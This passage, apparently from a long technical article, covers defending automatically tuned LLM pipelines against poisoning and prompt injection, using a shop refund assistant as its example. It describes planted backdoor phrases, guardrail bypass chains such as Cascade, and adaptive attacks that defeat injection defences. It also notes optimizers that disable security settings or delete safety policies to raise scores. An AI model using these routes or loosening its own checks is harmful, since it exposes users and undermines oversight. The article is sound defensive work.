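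The nine shops would also lose the useful lessons in each other's tickets. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents share reusable experience but keep personal preferences private. This should do more to protect privacy than to prevent poisoning, since a planted lesson looks like reusable experience. According to *AIM* (2026), no existing benchmark tests whether systems correctly separate private memories from shared ones.

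### Permissions the optimizer can't edit

The results for coding agents suggest that an optimizer might weaken security if it could change security settings and its score counted only useful work. It might turn on automatic approval, which added 18 points, and turn off network isolation and read-only mode, which lowered scores by 24.5 and 34 points. It wouldn't need a poisoned ticket to make any of these changes.

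*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, recommends that a modified harness never have broader access to files, networks or programs than the version it came from. *L3M* (2026) argues that someone other than the optimizer must control the evaluation criteria.

Existing designs differ in what they let automated optimization change. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) instructs its optimizer not to change the evaluator, the tools or the running code, but lets it edit the guard's policy and add lessons about permissions, so a misleading episode could still loosen a rule. *VERSE* (2026) lets an optimizer rewrite parts of its own harness, including code that checks tool calls, but loads new code only after a safety check and a test run. In *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent can change much of itself, but a separate supervisor can still stop it, replace it or restore an earlier version.

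*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a fixed limit on an agent's authority eventually blocks useful tasks, but that the agent shouldn't control its own limit either. It proposes letting authority grow with experience, up to a ceiling the agent can't change.

The shop could add a few lines of code to the refund tool to refuse any payment without a photo on file, and any payment above $50 without an employee's approval. The goodwill attack would then fail whatever the prompts contained. The poisoned rewriter would still produce worse searches, and the answering model might still promise a refund, but the tool wouldn't pay it. The same code would protect a hand-tuned assistant equally well, but it is more useful with an optimizer because the prompts change more often and fewer people read them.

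### What joint tuning needs to share

Joint optimization lets information from one part of a pipeline change another, and a planted phrase spreads the same way. The shop's optimizer used the answering model's failure to improve the rewriter. In DoorDash's grocery assistant, joint tuning trained the coordinating agent to pass customers' preferences to the other agents. A rule against sending any customer's text between agents would have prevented both that improvement and any attack that used the same route.

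The boundary could let through only certain kinds of information. The grocery assistant could pass on a preference chosen from a fixed list, such as "vegetarian", but no free text. During tuning, the parts could exchange scores instead of written critiques. TextGrad sends sentences from one part to another, and those sentences can contain a planted phrase. Optimas relies more on numerical scores for each part, and it outperformed competing methods in its own tests, so restricting text needn't ruin performance. But Optimas wasn't designed as a security boundary, and a boundary that lets scores through would let false ones through too.

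Developers also have an incentive to loosen restrictions when progress slows. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) first tunes a single skill file. When gains stop, it lifts the limits on which files the optimizer may edit, so the optimizer can change the agent's code as well. A person reviews the initial design, but the optimizer can then inspect and patch the code by itself. The shop could measure how much its own boundary reduces performance by tuning the assistant twice on the same clean tickets, once with free text passing between the parts and once with only scores and fixed choices. Repeating both runs with poisoned tickets would show how much protection the boundary provides.

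## Testing components and testing the whole pipeline

A boundary limits the damage a bad component can do, but a developer would prefer to keep bad components out of the pipeline. One way to do this is component-level verification, which means testing each component separately before adding it. The shop could test its refund tool, its retriever and any skill it downloads this way.

### What a test of one part can establish

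The refund tool is the easiest component to test because it's ordinary software with declared inputs and effects. The shop can call it without a photo, with another customer's order number, or with an amount above $50, and check that it rejects each call and changes nothing. Passing these tests shows that the tool won't issue a refund without a photo, whatever the prompts contain, but not that the photo is genuine or that the customer deserves the money.

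The shop could test the retriever by planting 20 labelled false tickets among its documents, running a fixed set of queries, and counting how often a false ticket reaches the top five results. The count holds only for those queries and documents, and it does not measure how false tickets affect the answer.

Skills are harder to test because a harmful instruction can be an ordinary English sentence. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections into a test set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They trained simple text classifiers on some collections, then tested the classifiers and three ready-made scanners on three others.

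| Detector, on unfamiliar collections | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

The scanners were given only each skill's main instruction text, and SkillSpector ran without its language model, so they may do better in normal use. The results also depend on the alert threshold. The Cisco figures count only alerts rated high or critical. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) counted a skill as flagged if it triggered a single alert of any kind. At that threshold, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones.

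Developers report much better results on their own test sets. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its tool, SkillFortify, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. The benign skills were synthetic, which the paper names as the main threat to the result. Simple pattern matching accounted for all 250 detections, and the more formal analysis of information flow added none. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports a combined accuracy score (F1) above 0.98 for its best model-based scanner, also on a benchmark from the same team.

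Running a skill and watching its effects may detect harm better than reading it. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that does this. On the benchmark from *Securing the AI Agent*, the scanner caught 96% of harmful skills and rarely rejected a benign one. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught 97% but flagged 54% of the benign skills. SkillSentry's result also comes from its own developers.

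False alarms matter because most skills are probably harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 skills are malicious. The best classifier in the table would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 618 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same problem in real marketplaces, which label between 6% and 46.8% of their skills suspicious. When the researchers compared 2,887 flagged cases with their surrounding software projects, only 15 still looked suspicious. Some malicious skills may be in legitimate-looking projects, so 15 could be too low, but the marketplace figures are almost certainly too high.

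None of these scanners seems well suited to detecting a skill that an optimizer has poisoned. An instruction for the assistant to waive the photo requirement for members of the goodwill programme would read like any other refund policy. To flag it, a scanner would need information showing that the programme doesn't exist.

### A retrieval method with a guarantee

A few methods offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test score. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much any one retrieved passage can influence an answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the bad passages, provided there are few enough of them. The main experiments assume at most one bad passage among ten.

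The model first answers the question ten times, each time seeing only one passage. Software extracts the keywords from each answer, counting a word at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach the threshold

$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". The model then writes its final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

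Suppose a customer asks whether a refund requires a photo, and all ten passages produce an answer, so the threshold is two. If one of the ten is the attacker's ticket, "goodwill programme" appears in one answer and the software drops it. If the attacker has two tickets among the ten, the phrase appears in two answers and the software keeps it. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one, and one such ticket is enough to keep the phrase.

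The method therefore protects only some questions. To identify them, the researchers' software lists every set of keywords that could survive, whatever the bad passage contains, and generates the final answer for each set. It certifies a question only if all of these answers are correct. The results below are for 100 questions about current events, answered by the small model Mistral-7B. The second version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions one token at a time instead of counting keywords.

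| Correct answers (%) | No attack | PoisonedRAG attack | Guaranteed under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69 | 16 | 0 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 72 | 38 |
| RobustRAG, token by token | 62 | 56 | 37 |

The worst attack on the keyword version would leave its accuracy between 38%, the guaranteed minimum, and 72%, its accuracy under PoisonedRAG, which may not be the strongest attack. The protection did not reduce the keyword version's accuracy, but it lowered the other version's by seven points. The loss was larger for longer texts, with the quality score for short biographies falling from 78 to between 63 and 71. Answers also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The guarantee weakens as the number of bad passages grows, and disappears when five of the ten passages are bad.

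Optimization can break the assumption behind the guarantee without changing RobustRAG. That assumption is about the passages the retriever returns, not the share of bad documents in the collection. Once the shop's tuned rewriter adds the planted phrase to its queries, an attacker who files three tickets containing that phrase may get all three into the top ten. An optimizer such as Optimas could also reduce the number of passages from ten to one, leaving no other passage to compare with a bad one.

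Newer methods address some of these limits. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) works one step earlier and tries to keep poisoned documents out of the results. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups from the retrieved texts and combines their numerical representations in a way that limits the influence of poisoned ones. Its default test has one poisoned text among eight, so it makes a similar assumption. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) selects documents that agree with each other and gives more weight to reliable ones, using signals such as their rank in the search results. Using rank makes sense for web search, where an attacker has difficulty reaching the top, but it could backfire in the shop, where the poisoned rewriter puts the attacker's ticket at the top.

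### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Suppose the shop forbids any software that can both read customer files and send data to outside addresses. One skill only reads files and another only sends web requests, so each passes when checked alone. An agent with both skills can do what the rule forbids. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two safe sets of capabilities can reach a forbidden one when combined, so guarantees about separate parts don't establish that the whole is safe.

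*Runaway Reaction* (2026) adds that if a combination is safe, each part is safe, but safe parts don't guarantee a safe combination. The paper counts the ordered sequences of actions that a skill makes possible. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences, so testing two such skills separately covers eight. If the skills have no capability in common, combining them allows 64 sequences, including those eight.

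Such combinations are common, at least in theory. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub against ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. The 651 skills that passed individually form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic check flagged 22% of them. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks. That would be about 14,000 cases, none of which could be found by scanning skills one at a time.

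Whether harm follows depends mostly on the model. When asked directly to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 started to do so in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The pair of skills determined what the agent could do, but it didn't make the model more likely to comply.

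Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, found larger effects when one skill's output became the next skill's input. In 150 test cases, one skill found a target, such as a file or a device, and another could act on it. Harm followed at most 1.7% of the time when only one of the two skills was available. When both were available and the task was worded neutrally, harm followed in 34% of trials on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 92% for DeepSeek-V4.

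In a second experiment, the agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. It installed the skill in about 1% of trials without a review and in 84% after another skill had approved the installation. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious of the five models, went from 0% to 25%. Pipelines often contain a component that checks the work of others, and this result suggests that later components may rely too heavily on its approval.

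*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to the software and hardware that run the pipeline. It studies a pipeline with a query rewriter, a guardrail model that blocks unsafe requests, and an answering model. The attack uses a software flaw to crash the rewriter, which is optional, so requests then skip it. A hardware fault changes the guardrail's copy of the request but not the answering model's, so the guardrail approves a different request from the one the answering model receives. An adversarial prompt then makes the answering model comply. Testing the guardrail separately would have found nothing wrong with it.

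The success rates of 57% to 77% in the paper are products of separate estimates. One of them is

$$0.973\times0.94\times0.82\approx0.75$$

for the hardware fault, the guardrail and the answering model. The first number comes from other researchers' work, and multiplying the three assumes that they are independent. The calculation also leaves out the chance of crashing the rewriter and of running on the same physical machine as the victim. *Cascade* therefore shows that such a chain is plausible, but the chance of success against a working service could be much lower.

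A hand-tuned pipeline with the same parts would have the same weaknesses, but automated tuning could make the consequences worse. For example, the safety policy that EvoSafeHarness deleted as redundant would have been a backup if one of the more specific checks had crashed. Tests in which every part works don't reward an optimizer for keeping backups.

### Why an earlier pass expires

A test result applies to the version tested. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned code repositories that an outsider could take over, affecting 121 skills listed in marketplaces. Whoever took over a repository could replace a skill after it had passed a scan. An optimizer also replaces parts after they have passed, though nobody intends harm. If the shop scans a refund skill and then tunes it for four rounds, it learns little about the final file from the scan.

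A passing test result can also become outdated for a component that hasn't changed. The shop's retriever may have ranked false tickets low on last month's queries, but the tuned rewriter now sends it different ones. Repeating the test with the old queries would give the same result as before, so the shop needs to test the retriever on queries from the new rewriter.

Engineers who tune by hand cause the same problem whenever they edit a prompt, but they usually know which parts they changed. A full security test after every round of a 50-round optimization would be expensive, so a practical compromise is to run quick checks on each accepted change and the full test on the version the team plans to release.

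### A release test for a tuned pipeline

The full test compares two complete copies of the assistant, the one in use and the newly tuned one. Both should have the same models, documents and tool software, so that only the tuned material differs. The shop sends each copy the same ordinary requests and attacks, including false tickets, instructions hidden in messages and requests with fake photos. Some runs should switch off one part, such as a guardrail, to see whether the others still stop the attacks. The shop counts the improper refunds, the honest customers refused and the ordinary tasks completed. If the optimizer's score includes security, the optimizer mustn't see the attacks used in this test.

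The number of attacks depends on the smallest change the shop wants to detect. Suppose the ASR rises from 5% to 10%. The shop accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a two-sided significance level of 5%) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (a power of 80%). The number of independent attacks on each version is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.05\times0.95+0.10\times0.90\big]}{(0.10-0.05)^2}\approx431$$

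A slightly different standard formula gives 435 runs per version, or 870 in total. With only 50 attacks on each version, the chance of detecting the rise would be about 16%.

| ASR before and after tuning | Attacks needed on each version |
|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |

The shop may need fewer attacks if it uses the same ones on both versions, because it can then compare the results attack by attack. If 6% of attacks succeed only against the new version and 1% only against the old one, about 220 attacks are enough.

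Similar attacks, by contrast, make a set of tests less informative than the same number of independent tests. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 629 security cases, but many of them combine the same few attack goals with different tasks. Suppose the shop runs 435 tests, using 29 attack texts 15 times each, and results for the same text have a correlation of 0.2. The tests then carry about as much information as 114 independent ones. The shop would learn more by writing new kinds of attack than by repeating the ones it has.

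Even a large test can miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in it, so someone should also read the changed text. Comparison software can show which lines the optimizer added or deleted. That person should look for rules that apply only when a message contains a certain phrase, deleted prohibitions, and names that don't appear in the shop's own documents. A search of the help pages for "goodwill programme" would take a few seconds and find nothing, which is reason enough to reject the change.

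### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks run in a loop much like an optimizer's, with the attack's success as the score. *AutoDojo* offers a weaker version that is practical for routine testing. Its attacker receives only a success-or-failure result for each injection and gets six rounds of revision.

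| Defence | Fixed attacks (ASR) | Adapted attacks (ASR) | Source of adapted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, which detects injections | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |
| DataFilter, which removes injections | 12.6% | 33.4% | *AutoDojo* |
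| DRIFT, which restricts tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% | *AutoDojo* |

(The *AutoDojo* rows are for an agent running GPT-4o mini.)

Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 28% in *AutoDojo*. Their attacker could see the detector's confidence score and used a different model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the 28% figure shows that even an attack with few resources and very little feedback can defeat a detector that had stopped every fixed attack.

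RPO, one of the 12 defences, is especially relevant to tuned pipelines because it uses an optimizer to find a prompt that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The prompt is tuned against a collection of attacks, some of them automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates of 96% and 98% against RPO on HarmBench. Tuned harnesses can overfit to known attacks in the same way, and a release test that reused those attacks wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

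Defences that restrict an agent's actions held up better in *AutoDojo*. CaMeL and the newer ROPE, which both track where data came from, mostly resisted the adapted attacks, though CaMeL reduced useful work more than any other defence on four of the five models. The choice of model also affects how effective a defence appears. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed injections only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have seemed effective on it.

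The wording of the user's task also affected the results. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54% when the user left the action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An optimizer could create a similar weakness by writing a prompt that tells the shop's answering model to follow whatever procedure the retrieved passages describe. A planted ticket would then no longer have to look like an instruction to change what the assistant does.

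For the before-and-after comparison, the shop should run a new adaptive attack on each version with the same number of attempts. Attacks adapted to the old prompt may fail on the new one only because the wording has changed, which would make the new version look safer than it is. Human testers should attack both versions too. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers as a group succeeded in every case.
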